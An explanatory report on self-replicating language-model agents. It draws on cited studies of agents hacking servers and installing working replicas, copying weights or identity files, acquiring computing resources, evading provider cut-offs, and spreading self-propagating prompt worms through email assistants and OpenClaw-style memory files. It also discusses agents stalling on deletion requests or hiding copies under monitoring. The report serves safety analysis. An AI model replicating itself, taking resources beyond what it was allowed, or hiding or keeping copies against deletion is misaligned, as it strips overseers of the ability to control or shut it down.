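# Self-replicating AI agents that acquire resources without strategic planning

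## What self-replicating AI agents are

A self-replicating AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that can set up a working copy of itself that runs without the original. John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself. Worms, which spread by copying themselves from machine to machine, are a routine part of computer crime. A language model adds the ability to read an error message, guess what went wrong and try something else. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into weakly protected test servers and install working copies of themselves. Some of the copies then did the same to the next server.

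A self-replicating AI agent could spread without any long-term aim, because making another copy or taking over another machine is the next step in whatever it is doing. Many writers on the dangers of such agents have in mind an AI that spreads to serve a distant goal.

### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a file of numbers. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models Air and colleagues used, that file is about 119 gigabytes. Qwen3.5 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the file and run it. The makers of Claude and GPT don't release their weights, so customers send text to a company's servers and get text back. Running a model to produce output is called inference, and it occupies expensive chips for as long as it continues.

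A language model only writes text, so it cannot copy anything on its own. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, a set of tests for self-replication, state that a language model without tools cannot self-replicate in practice. The model's tools, memory and instructions come from the software around it, called the harness or, by some authors, the scaffold. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe how the two work together. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it can take. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes its next action, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next action.

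An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can act as well as answer. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, describes the program that carries the agent from one turn to the next as "at the heart" of the agent. In existing systems, that program is part of the harness. Much of what makes one agent different from another is ordinary text. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, a few text files give the model a lasting identity and memory, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, and the agent reads the file describing its personality at the start of every session.

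An engineer at a small company might ask a coding agent to get a long series of software tests to pass, and leave it logged in to the company's cloud account overnight. The tests are slow on one machine, so the model writes a command to rent a second, and the harness runs it. Further commands install the harness on the new machine, copy over the agent's instructions and its notes on the tests, and start the harness there. Two instances of the agent are now working through the tests, although nobody mentioned copying and no step required long-term planning. The second instance has the same instructions and the same access to the account, so if the tests still seem slow, it can rent a third machine.

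### What a working copy needs

The second instance needs a model to call, a harness, instructions, a machine to run on and some way to keep running. If any of these is missing, the instance stops or never starts.

A copy of an agent can either hold the model's weights itself or call a model that somebody else runs. Because of this distinction, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested mainly models with downloadable weights. A copy that calls a company's model depends on that company's server, and both the original and the copy stop if the company switches it off. But this kind of copy is far easier to make. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay posted on the Alignment Forum in March 2026, puts the text that defines an OpenClaw agent at around 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the size of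 a big weights file. Everything else in the harness is free to download. According to the essay, the agent only has to copy its defining text to a server and start an instance that uses it.

Once a copy is started, it has to be kept running. Someone or something must pay for the machine and the inference, restart the program when it crashes and keep access to the account. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives this more weight than most. Its *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, breaks replication "in the wild" into obtaining the weights, deploying onto new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting on those computers. AISI concludes that a model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, though a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

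An agent that needs many things from outside still seems to fit the definition of self-replicating. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that no known organism would qualify if the definition ruled out outside help. A virus uses its host's entire machinery for copying, and people need amino acids that their own bodies cannot make. The agent's dependence still matters in practice, because someone else may be able to withhold what it needs.

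### Copies that can copy again

In this report, self-replication means that an agent does more than copy its files: it sets up a working copy of itself that runs without the original. Most researchers use a similar definition. Pan and colleagues require a running, separate copy with the same functions, and they count a trial as successful only if both the copied model and the copied harness are running and respond to queries. They do not require the copy to show that it can replicate, but they argue that it could because it has everything the original had.

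Air and colleagues tested that last step. They count a replication as successful if the replica answers requests. Chain replication, in which the replica launches an agent against a new target, is a separate and stricter standard. AISI has a similar test, in which an agent must deploy a copy across a network and the copy must then do the same.

Raizada and colleagues define self-replication as making a functioning, running copy that can persist, but they also count results that fall short of this. The lowest of their six levels is a plain file copy within one folder. The higher levels progress from starting a new process to reaching a neighbouring virtual machine to spreading across a network. Across eight models and five tasks, they recorded 26 successes in 40 attempts, or 65%. Some of those successes involved no running copy, and in one task, a harmless script set to restart on a schedule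 counts in place of the agent. The 65% is therefore a poor guide to how often these models can replicate.

It matters whether a copy can make further copies. If only the original can, the number of copies rises no faster than one agent can make them, and it stops rising when that agent stops. Hintze takes the requirement that copies be able to replicate from evolutionary biology, where fitness counts only offspring that can themselves reproduce. He also refers to von Neumann's account, in which a self-replicating machine needs a description of itself that it uses twice, as instructions for building the offspring and as something to copy into it. An agent's prompt, the text that tells it what to do, can serve both purposes. In the longest chain that Air and colleagues ran, each agent carried out the prompt and also passed it on, so every copy was instructed to make another. The imaginary coding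 agent passed on notes about software tests, so its copy can replicate but will do so only if the tests give it a reason to.

### Acquiring resources, and ARA

Resource acquisition means gaining computing power, money, accounts or access beyond what the agent was given. It often goes with copying, though either can happen alone. An agent might rent ten machines to finish one calculation and never copy itself, or start a second copy of itself on a machine it already had. The coding agent's use of the company's login to rent a machine is a borderline case. The engineer had left the account open, and whether the extra machine went beyond what she gave the agent depends on whether she would have approved it if asked.

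Kinniment and colleagues put the two together under the name autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. They wrote their 2023 report as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a team that later took the name METR. On their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can, without human help:

- make money, for instance by freelance work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into computing power;
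- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when an approach is failing and switch to another.

The agents tested in 2023 were nowhere near meeting this definition. It does not require a system to be able to steal its own weights from its developer, though readers might expect it to. The threshold was meant to be useful even if the weights had already leaked, and the weights of open-weight models are normally public already.

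Later publications use similar terms for different sets of abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines ARA as an ability to create or maintain copies or variants of oneself "in various circumstances", and does not mention money. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomous replication into adapting to a new environment and exfiltration, in which a model transfers its own weights to an external server. An agent that was built on a free model and paid for its own rented machines could have ARA in the 2023 sense without exfiltrating anything. A claim that a system can or cannot "autonomously replicate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. Here, ARA means the ability to gain resources, make copies and cope with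 new obstacles without human help.

### Being able to, and doing it

ARA is a capability, something a system can do when it tries. A system's propensity for ARA is its tendency to try. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensities as how often, and why, systems use the capabilities that undermine control.

Most tests of replication are designed to measure capability separately from propensity. When an agent refused a task, Kinniment and colleagues edited out the refusal and let the run continue, because they wanted to know about agents' ability "rather than their inclination". Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their success rates. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 first-stage runs and produced a working replica in 9 of the other 47, so its success rate is 19% with refusals excluded and 7% with them included. The higher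 figure is the one to use if the concern is that someone could train the refusals away, which is possible with any open-weight model.

Models that are highly capable of replicating can differ widely in their propensity to do so. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had agents keep an online service running under heavy load, a job for which making a few copies of themselves is a sensible response. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials. The Qwen model made more copies than needed in every trial, 66 in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 and never exceeded the number needed. A test that recorded only whether each model could replicate would have scored them the same.

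### Who starts the copying, and who is in charge

Sometimes a person tells an agent to replicate. In *Personality self-replicators*, a woman called Alice tells her agent to copy itself onto a cloud service. While she sleeps, it uses her login to create a server, copies its files across and starts the second instance. Her request isn't malicious, but a criminal could give a similar order to copy an agent onto stolen machines, and Air and colleagues expect criminal and state-aligned groups to have reasons to do so. In both cases a person supplies the motive, and the open questions are whether the model will comply and whether it is able to.

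In other cases an agent copies itself in the course of some other task, as the coding agent did. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which the instructions never ask for replication and the agent has to respond to a condition such as sustained heavy load. The paper uses "autonomous intent" to mean an internal decision to replicate, based on the system's state as the agent perceives it, with no outside command. An agent could have this kind of intent without looking further ahead than the next reading of the load. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an agent would take more computing power because developers train models to be very aggressive about solving the problem in front of them, with whatever means they find.

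Some populations of copies carry on with nobody in charge. This can happen when an operator loses interest in her agents but the bills go on being paid, or when an agent ends up on a hosting network that no one supervises. Air and colleagues warn that once agents have left the infrastructure they started on and begun to replicate, there is "no single off switch", because each copy has to be found and disabled separately. By then, the first agent's purpose may hardly matter. *Personality self-replicators* compares such agents to chain letters, which people pass on whether or not they are true.

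None of this obviously requires strategic planning, which means choosing actions now for their effect on a distant goal. Researchers who assess the danger often assume that it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A population of agents with no owner could meet that definition without planning, but the report says loss of control would probably require systems that carry out complex plans over long periods. Uuk and colleagues accept that control could be lost to an AI that does not seek power. They exclude that possibility from their review on the reasonable ground that a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from.

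Computer worms show that a population of copies can grow and do damage even if no copy has a plan of its own. But a worm needs very little computing power, while an AI agent has to run a language model whenever it acts, and someone has to provide the chips for that.

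## How spreading differs from strategic planning

An AI agent copying itself does not show whether it planned to, since computer worms spread without planning. Long before language models could operate computers, writers on AI risk predicted that advanced AI would copy itself and gather resources, because a system that planned well would recognize that copies and resources help with almost any goal.

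### Why a planner would copy itself

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drives" for tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. Money would pay for chess books and tutors, and more computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. It also has a reason to copy itself and scatter the copies, because losing any one of them would then matter less.

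*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes instrumental convergence, the idea that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims because those aims raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future has reason to preserve itself, since it can help achieve that goal later if it still exists. But a software agent that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any one copy if others with the same goal will carry on.

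Philosophers still dispute how much the argument proves. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports two recent objections. Gallow accepts that some intermediate goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them, and Thorstad argues that the existing mathematical theorems on power-seeking do not show what they are supposed to. Tarsney's partial defence represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. Each option leads to a smaller tree, *t*, and the agent values the option by the best it could do from there on:

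*u*(*t*) = max *u*(*l*), over all *l* in *L*(*t*)

Here *L*(*t*) is the set of lotteries open to the agent, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that its possible strategies would produce, and *u*(*l*) is the expected value of one of them. An option that leaves open everything another does, and more, is at least as good for any goal, because adding to a set cannot lower its maximum. But often each option leaves open something that the other rules out. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, ranks every pair of options, so in many situations nobody can predict the agent's choice without knowing what it ultimately wants. The argument is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

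For the argument to apply at all, a system has to choose its actions in something like this way. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets three conditions:

- advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as hacking, research or persuasion;
- agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world;
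- strategic awareness: the model it plans with represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining power over people and the real world.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, meets the second condition but not the third, because it models only the game. Thermostats and forest fires do not plan at all.

### What expansion does without

In this report, expansion means growth in copies or resources that results from repeated local steps without a long-term plan. It does not require advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. Pan and colleagues recorded self-replication by models small enough to run on a personal computer.

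Agentic planning is harder to rule out. A worm with fixed code does not plan, but a language-model agent has to plan to get a copy running on an unfamiliar machine. Carlsmith does not require objectives to be long-term, so an agent that spends ten minutes working out how to install its harness counts as planning.

The remaining condition is strategic awareness. A language model has learned a great deal from its training text about money, computing power and being switched off. It can probably tell you what would happen if it had more computing power, which is one of the questions Carlsmith uses to explain the condition. But Carlsmith also requires the system to use that knowledge in making its plans. The coding agent rented a second machine because the tests were slow, not because of what the machine might let it do later. An agent can therefore expand without strategic awareness even if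 its model knows a lot about power, as long as that knowledge doesn't influence what the agent does.

In a footnote, Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy, though they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. An expanding AI agent does not fit neatly into this comparison, since it can have plenty of intelligence and apply all of it to the next step.

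### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 a worm began to spread across the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. It reached thousands of them, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991). Every copy ran the same fixed code, which looked for other machines, tried a set list of ways in, and installed a copy wherever one worked. The worm also guessed passwords, but used them only to reach more machines.

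Robert Morris, the graduate student who wrote the worm, had a further purpose. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on the appeal of his conviction, explains that he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, and wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. Morris realised that programmers could protect their machines by making them falsely answer "yes", so he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He expected routine shutdowns, every week or two, to clear the extra copies.

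Morris had badly underestimated how often copies of his worm would reach the same machine. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours. If all had got in, a rule that let one in seven duplicates keep running would have left about 32 surplus copies there by morning. Spafford describes the rule slightly differently, with one copy in seven skipping the check for an existing copy, but the result is the same. At the University of Utah, the number of processes waiting to run on a gateway machine rose from its normal level of below ten to 100 within about an hour, and Princeton's main computer crashed.

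Morris soon saw what was happening and contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm. The network and its machines were so overloaded that the message took more than a day to get through.

Morris did all the strategic planning in this episode. He considered how programmers would respond and prepared a countermeasure. The worm carried only the resulting ratio, which it could not revise when machines began to fail. It kept making copies long after they had defeated his aim of staying unnoticed. Someone judging the worm only by its behaviour might easily have credited it with a plan of its own, because it hid its files and got round a defence that nobody had yet tried.

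### Four cases

The Morris worm is the simplest of four cases, which range from copying without any reasoning to copying as part of a long-term plan. A fixed-code worm like this one stops wherever its steps no longer work. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that patching the flaws a traditional worm relies on can halt its spread. The worm they built runs a language model on the machines it has taken over and uses it to work out a separate approach to each new target. It is far more flexible than the Morris worm but does not need to plan any further ahead, because a person can supply the goal and the model can reason only about the next machine.

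The next kind of agent copies itself to finish a task, such as the coding agent or the agents that Zhang and colleagues asked to keep a busy service running. The task gives the agent a reason to copy itself and determines how many copies are enough, but the agent can still make too many. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns of agents that disregard quotas or instructions not to proliferate, and so take up resources that other critical services need. It treats hiding the copies or evading detection as a more serious risk.

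In the third case, selection can produce some of the same results as a plan. If an agent's copies vary, the ones that spread best will become more common, whatever any of them was trying to do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of agents that need electricity to grow and make copies. If selection favoured independent growth, they might start to compete with people for electricity. The lineage, meaning an agent and all the copies descended from it, would then look as though it were pursuing electricity, even if no single agent had planned to.

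The fourth case, Omohundro's chess robot, copies itself now so that it can play games years later, and it plans for the possibility that an engineer will try to unplug it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* questions whether such planning is easy, arguing that a goal as open-ended as eliminating all potential obstacles has too many possible subgoals for a system to handle without built-in values to tell it which are worth pursuing. This is a fair objection to a planner that tries to consider everything, but it is less reassuring about language models, which have learned from human writing a good sense of which steps are worth considering.

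### What an observer could test

All four produce copies, so counting copies will not separate them. They ought to behave differently when circumstances change.

One way to tell the two apart is to separate the immediate payoff from the long-term one. Suppose the engineer tells the coding agent that a new machine would speed up tonight's tests but that the company will wipe it tomorrow. An agent that is only trying to finish the tests should still rent it. If the machine is instead too slow to help tonight but will stay online for months with nobody checking it, that agent has no reason to want it, whereas a planner with a distant goal might. For the result to mean much, renting the machine must take little money or effort and carry little risk. Carlsmith notes that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar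 cheque. A planner that passes up a more demanding or risky opportunity may just be waiting for a better one.

The opposite experiment changes the wording and keeps the payoffs the same. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side in a simulated world with almost no energy left, where each could attack the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. The published figures imply only six trials of each version, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the drop is large. It suggests that the agents were responding at least partly to how the prompt described the situation. An agent with a settled plan should be less sensitive to wording, although it might reasonably care less about winning if it believed that nothing real was at stake.

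Secrecy looks like a more direct test of planning. A planner that expects people to delete its copies has a reason to make fewer while someone is watching. An agent that copies itself to handle a heavy load should do so whether or not anyone is watching. An observer could run the same task with and without signs of monitoring and compare the number of copies. But the Morris worm hid because its author programmed it to, and a model may have learned in training to be careful whenever a prompt mentions monitoring. Fewer copies under monitoring would therefore be some evidence of planning, but not conclusive. Finding no difference would also be weak evidence if the agent had guessed that both runs were tests.

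A long-term planner should also gather resources before it has a use for them. Omohundro argues that it will want them early so that it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. In another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, agents running on GPT-4o-mini moved around a grid collecting energy. Each step used one or two units, and reproducing used 150. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but gave no goal. Most agents reproduced as soon as they had about 150 units, while a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a range of reproductive strategies, from immediate to cautious. But energy was plentiful, so an agent that was just slow to choose reproduction would also have built up a reserve. The agents' memories also lasted only three steps, which makes it unlikely that they were saving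 for anything. A reserve would be evidence of planning only if the agent later used it for something it had been saving for.

Copies of an agent can coordinate without strategic planning. Copies that share a long-term goal have reason to divide up work, pass resources to one another and accept the loss of some of their number, but much simpler systems do some of this too. When two copies of the Morris worm detected each other on one machine, a random choice marked one of them to shut down. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport writes that in the agent swarms programmers now use, one loop of prompts breaks a step into smaller steps and sends each to another loop. He thinks "prompt management strategy" is a better description than "swarm". Division of labour is therefore weak evidence of strategic planning when the harness has arranged it. Stronger evidence would be copies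 that nobody had connected seeking each other out, and one of them giving up machines that its own task needed so that another could keep running.

The clearest difference may be in what happens once copying no longer serves the task, for example because the load has fallen or the tests have passed. A fixed-code worm keeps copying. An agent that was copying for the sake of the task should stop, though it may leave old copies running. A planner has a reason to keep the copies, because they could be useful for something else. Since carelessness and planning can both leave spare copies running, an observer could test for planning by asking the agent to delete them. A careless agent has no reason to object, but a planner has a reason to stall, or to delete the visible copies and keep one elsewhere. Selection complicates this test, because a lineage might also persist without planning if the copies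 that survived were the ones that failed to shut down.

### Short plans and long ones

Language-model agents do plan when they copy themselves. In most of the runs that Pan and colleagues analysed, the agent first explored its surroundings to learn what it was made of and how it ran. It then wrote a procedure for copying itself and revised it as obstacles came up. Some of this planning came from the harness, which prompted the model to set out three steps ahead each time it acted. The goal of replicating came from the agent's instructions, and the plan was complete once the copy was running.

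Expansion and strategic planning differ in how far the plan reaches and what it is for. Both are matters of degree. A plan to rent a machine for ten minutes is clearly local, and a plan to have copies in thirty countries before anyone notices is clearly strategic. An agent that sets up a spare copy on Friday in case the server fails over the weekend is somewhere between the two, and many engineers would call that good practice. Carlsmith makes a similar concession about people. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is a reflex and arranging a trip is a plan, but all complex thought is made of simple steps, so a behaviour built from reflexes can still be planning.

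An agent can also copy itself for different reasons that look the same from the outside. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which an automated process periodically shuts down parts of a service to reclaim resources. An agent that responds by starting new copies might be trying to keep itself alive, or it might be restoring a service it is supposed to keep running. The copies would look identical in both cases, so an observer would need to change something, such as whether the service still had any users, to tell the two apart.

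An agent that spreads without a plan could also begin to plan strategically. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate, but note that AI companies are training models to pursue longer goals. They cite METR's estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, which is eightfold in a year. That estimate measures what agents can do when someone gives them a long task, not whether they will adopt long-term goals of their own, let alone the goal of spreading. But an agent that can manage a month-long project has to think weeks ahead about what it will need, which is likely to include computing power and working copies of itself. The more often agents reason this way, the fewer will expand without a plan.

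### Whether the difference matters

The distinction between spreading and strategic planning may make no practical difference to someone whose servers have been overrun. Each site that the Morris worm disrupted spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with it, whatever Morris had intended. He argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage, but the Second Circuit held that they needed to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. Spafford argues that the terms for such programs should leave out intent and classify them by how they spread, because people often cannot tell what a program's author intended.

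This is a sensible way to assign blame and name things, but it is less helpful for deciding what to look for. Unplanned expansion tends to be conspicuous because the agent has no reason to hold back. People discovered the Morris worm largely because it made machines very slow. A planner would try to avoid such signs, so a search for overloaded machines and sudden bills could miss it. The remedies also differ. If an agent copies itself because of its task, ending the task should remove that reason, but a planner would still have a reason to copy itself.

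Carlsmith argues that systems which do not seek power are much easier to contain because they will not try to keep what they have when people try to stop them. That may be too optimistic for systems that replicate. The Morris worm was not designed to block warnings, but its copies together delayed a warning about the worm from Harvard by more than a day.

Programmers had published patches for every flaw the worm used about a day after it appeared, and the worm had no way to get around them. An agent worm like the one Guan and colleagues describe might look for another way in if a patch blocked it from the next machine, which would not require a long-term plan. But it would have no reason to act before it encountered the patch, whereas a planner would have reason to prepare for defences that did not exist yet. Such preparation, for example leaving an idle copy on a machine that no current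 task needs, would be better evidence of strategy than a large number of active copies.

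## What gets copied

Some copies hold the model's weights, which could take up a hundred gigabytes. Others call a company's model and could be only a few pages of text. A piece of text can also pass from one agent to the next, carrying an instruction to pass it on again. Who can switch a copy off depends on which of these kinds it is.

### Weights with a harness

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters, which are the learned numbers in it, times the space each one takes up. At the common setting of two bytes per parameter, two of the models that Air and colleagues tested come to:

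- Qwen3.6-27B: 27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 gigabytes
- Qwen3.5-122B-A10B: 122 billion × 2 bytes = 244 gigabytes

The larger model's file in the experiments was only about 119 gigabytes, or one byte per parameter, so it was presumably a compressed version. Compression stores each number less precisely, which usually reduces quality slightly. The model ran on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which could not have held the full 244-gigabyte version.

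A home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would take 12 hours to send the 54-gigabyte file and more than two days to send the 244-gigabyte one. Between data centres, at a gigabit a second, the smaller file would take about 7 minutes and the larger about 33. For an agent already running in a data centre, file size is therefore probably less of an obstacle than the hardware at the other end. The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run them, and most office computers have far less than 54 gigabytes of such memory.

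A new copy can get its weights from a public source instead of its parent. In a minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded it from there. Nobody had suggested this. If Hugging Face took the model down, new copies would lose that source, but any existing copy could still send its own weights.

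A copied weight file is identical to the original unless the agent compresses it or an error occurs during the transfer. If the copy behaves differently, the cause is more likely to be its instructions, notes or surroundings. This assumes that the agent can access its own weights. Air and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can't, so those agents installed Qwen's weights instead. The new agents worked but were not copies of the agents that set them up.

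Once the transfer is complete, the copy doesn't depend on an outside model provider. It still needs electricity and a machine that someone pays for or that was taken over without the owner noticing. Anyone who wants to stop it has to get access to that machine through the hosting company or the owner.

### Identity files

An agent has much less to copy if it leaves its model behind. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that in OpenClaw, one file holds the agent's personality and values, another holds its operating rules and start-up routine, and others hold its memories. *Personality self-replicators* puts the size of these files at 50 kilobytes, which is perhaps 8,000 words of English. About 51,000 public copies of OpenClaw's code existed when the essay appeared, so a new instance has many places to get the code. In the essay's example, Alice's agent copies itself, and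 the new instance has the same personality and roughly the same goals.

The author, who posts as Egg Syntax, later credited AISI's RepliBench with describing this kind of copying first, under the label "API only". The copy sends requests to a company's model through a connection called an API, which it needs a paid-up account to use. The copy itself can run on a small server, which some hosting companies offer free.

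One commenter on *Personality self-replicators*, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, doubted that such agents could afford to spread. The commenter thought they needed an expensive leading model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, to be effective, and that crypto scams were unlikely to pay for many copies. The commenter also found the agent too passive to spread unasked, because it kept checking in before acting. Egg Syntax agreed with most of this.

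Both points are reasonable, but neither is permanent. Some of the asking comes from the harness, which users can turn off, as Air and colleagues did for their experiments. The rest is a habit from training, which anyone with an open-weight model can try to train away. The reader expected this to change once open-weight models could do what the leading models did in March 2026, and guessed that this would take six to nine months. By May, on Air and colleagues' test, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B had matched GPT-5.4, one of the two leading models, with each producing a working replica in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. It was still well behind the other, Claude Opus 4.6, which the reader had in mind and which managed 81%.

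Another reader thought these agents would be hard to stop because they could move from one provider to the next or fall back on an open-weight model. Egg Syntax replied that open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so a capable agent had to rely on one of a few companies, which could cut it off. This would become much harder once many different agents used many different models. Egg Syntax put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams that people start themselves.

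A company can refuse to serve an agent only if it can recognise the agent's requests. One reader expected the volume of calls to reveal the agents. Egg Syntax was less sure, because providers together handle tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and a successful agent would try to make its requests look like everyone else's. But an agent that didn't pay its bill would lose service even if nobody recognised it.

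In a similar case in 2025, some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o model shared prompts that brought out an "awakened" persona, which talked about its own continuity. The persona spread by persuading people to run the prompts, so people did the copying. According to *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026), a LessWrong post, OpenAI suppressed it by training its models not to support such personas, then sending suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat service. The prompts still exist, but they do not reliably recreate the character in another company's model.

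Identity files can therefore produce a close copy on the same model and a poor one on another. The post also describes an attempt to make a closer copy by adjusting the model's weights. The researchers first trained a version of GPT-4o to suit an awakened persona. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what a successor should be like, and the two models generated 50 conversations to train an ordinary GPT-4o on. To test the copy, the researchers showed the original persona pairs of answers, one its own and one from the copy, and asked it to pick its own.

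The original picked correctly 29 times out of 50, not clearly better than guessing. It did no better against a version of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, trained on the same conversations. In both cases the copy also had the persona's prompt. Without the prompt, the original spotted the GPT-4o copy 49 times out of 50, so even after training, the resemblance depended heavily on the prompt. Fifty trials are too few to rule out an ability to tell them apart, since a judge that was right two times in three could easily score 29. Agents that sound alike can also act differently when they have to do something like rent a server.

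An agent that switches models to escape a ban may become a rather different agent. This would be a problem for a planner that wanted its copies to share its goals, but it matters less for expansion, which only requires the altered copy to keep copying. Any changes in its files can pass to its own copies.

### Self-spreading prompts

The smallest thing that can spread is a passage of text inside a message. The agent that receives it already has its own model, harness and accounts, which its owner set up for other reasons. The text is copied from agent to agent, and each agent that accepts it does part of what the previous one did. This is not strictly self-replication by an agent, because no agent sets up a copy of itself.

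Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built the first well-known example of self-spreading text and named it Morris-II, after the 1988 Morris worm. They tested it on email assistants that search a user's old messages for relevant ones and give them to a language model as background for a new draft. When the search picked up an email containing the self-spreading text, the model could reproduce the text in its draft. Once the user sent the draft, the recipient's assistant stored it, and the process could begin again.

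The researchers simulated this with the mailboxes of 20 employees from the Enron email archive. When the model had 20 old emails to draw on and was replying to a message or expanding a draft, the whole sequence succeeded about one time in five. At that rate, someone who writes to dozens of people a day would spread the text to several new assistants a day, provided that those people use the same kind of assistant.

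Cohen and colleagues also followed the text along chains of 20 hops. Up to the eleventh hop, the model copied it word for word and leaked private information with it more than 90% of the time. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model was reading. These rates apply only if the search finds the message at each hop, which in practice it often would not. But the researchers counted only exact copies, and a slightly reworded version might have worked just as well. They ran the tests in a laboratory, on an email application they had written, so the results show that such text can spread but not that it would get far through real email.

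Agents like OpenClaw are more exposed because they keep their instructions in files that they can edit themselves. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) examines three open-source frameworks of this type. In the sequence it describes, an agent writes an outsider's text into one of its files, later reads the file back as part of its instructions, and then takes a consequential action, such as messaging other agents. Many of these agents run on a schedule to check for work, so the second and third steps can happen with no user present. In each framework, the text passed through three agents with no human action after the first message. It also crossed from one framework to another without being adapted.

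Zha and Wang then switched off the abilities the text relied on. With messaging off, the text stayed in the agent's files but could not spread, while with file-writing off, it could spread but did not persist. Turning off both stopped it but also removed much of the agent's intended function. They tested only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which complied every time. Both models were old and fairly small by May 2026, and stronger ones might well refuse more often.

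Self-spreading text is the least accurate of these copies because it usually has to pass through a language model, which may summarise or reword it. In the *AgentWorm* experiments on OpenClaw, the text travelled up to five hops and faded mainly because of these changes. Sandboxing, which isolates an agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the spread completely.

An owner can also break the chain by deleting the text, but has to find every place where the agent has stored it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes hostile instructions in a model's weights from those in its memory or its harness, because the repairs are different. Replacing the model leaves a bad entry in memory, and an agent that has saved the contents of the original email still has them after the email is deleted. A cleaned agent could also pick the text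 up again from another agent in the same chat.

### Less skill, and less separation

Copying weights takes the most skill. The agent has to find a machine with the right chips, get a huge file onto it and set up the software that runs the model. Breaking into the machine may be the easier part. In Air and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained full control of the target server in 9 of 25 runs but never got a replica working.

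An agent that copies only its identity files avoids most of this, because a company is already running the model. A self-spreading prompt requires even less of the agent carrying it, which only has to repeat a passage in a message. GPT-4o-mini can do that. Writing the passage takes most of the skill, and a person can do it once for the whole chain.

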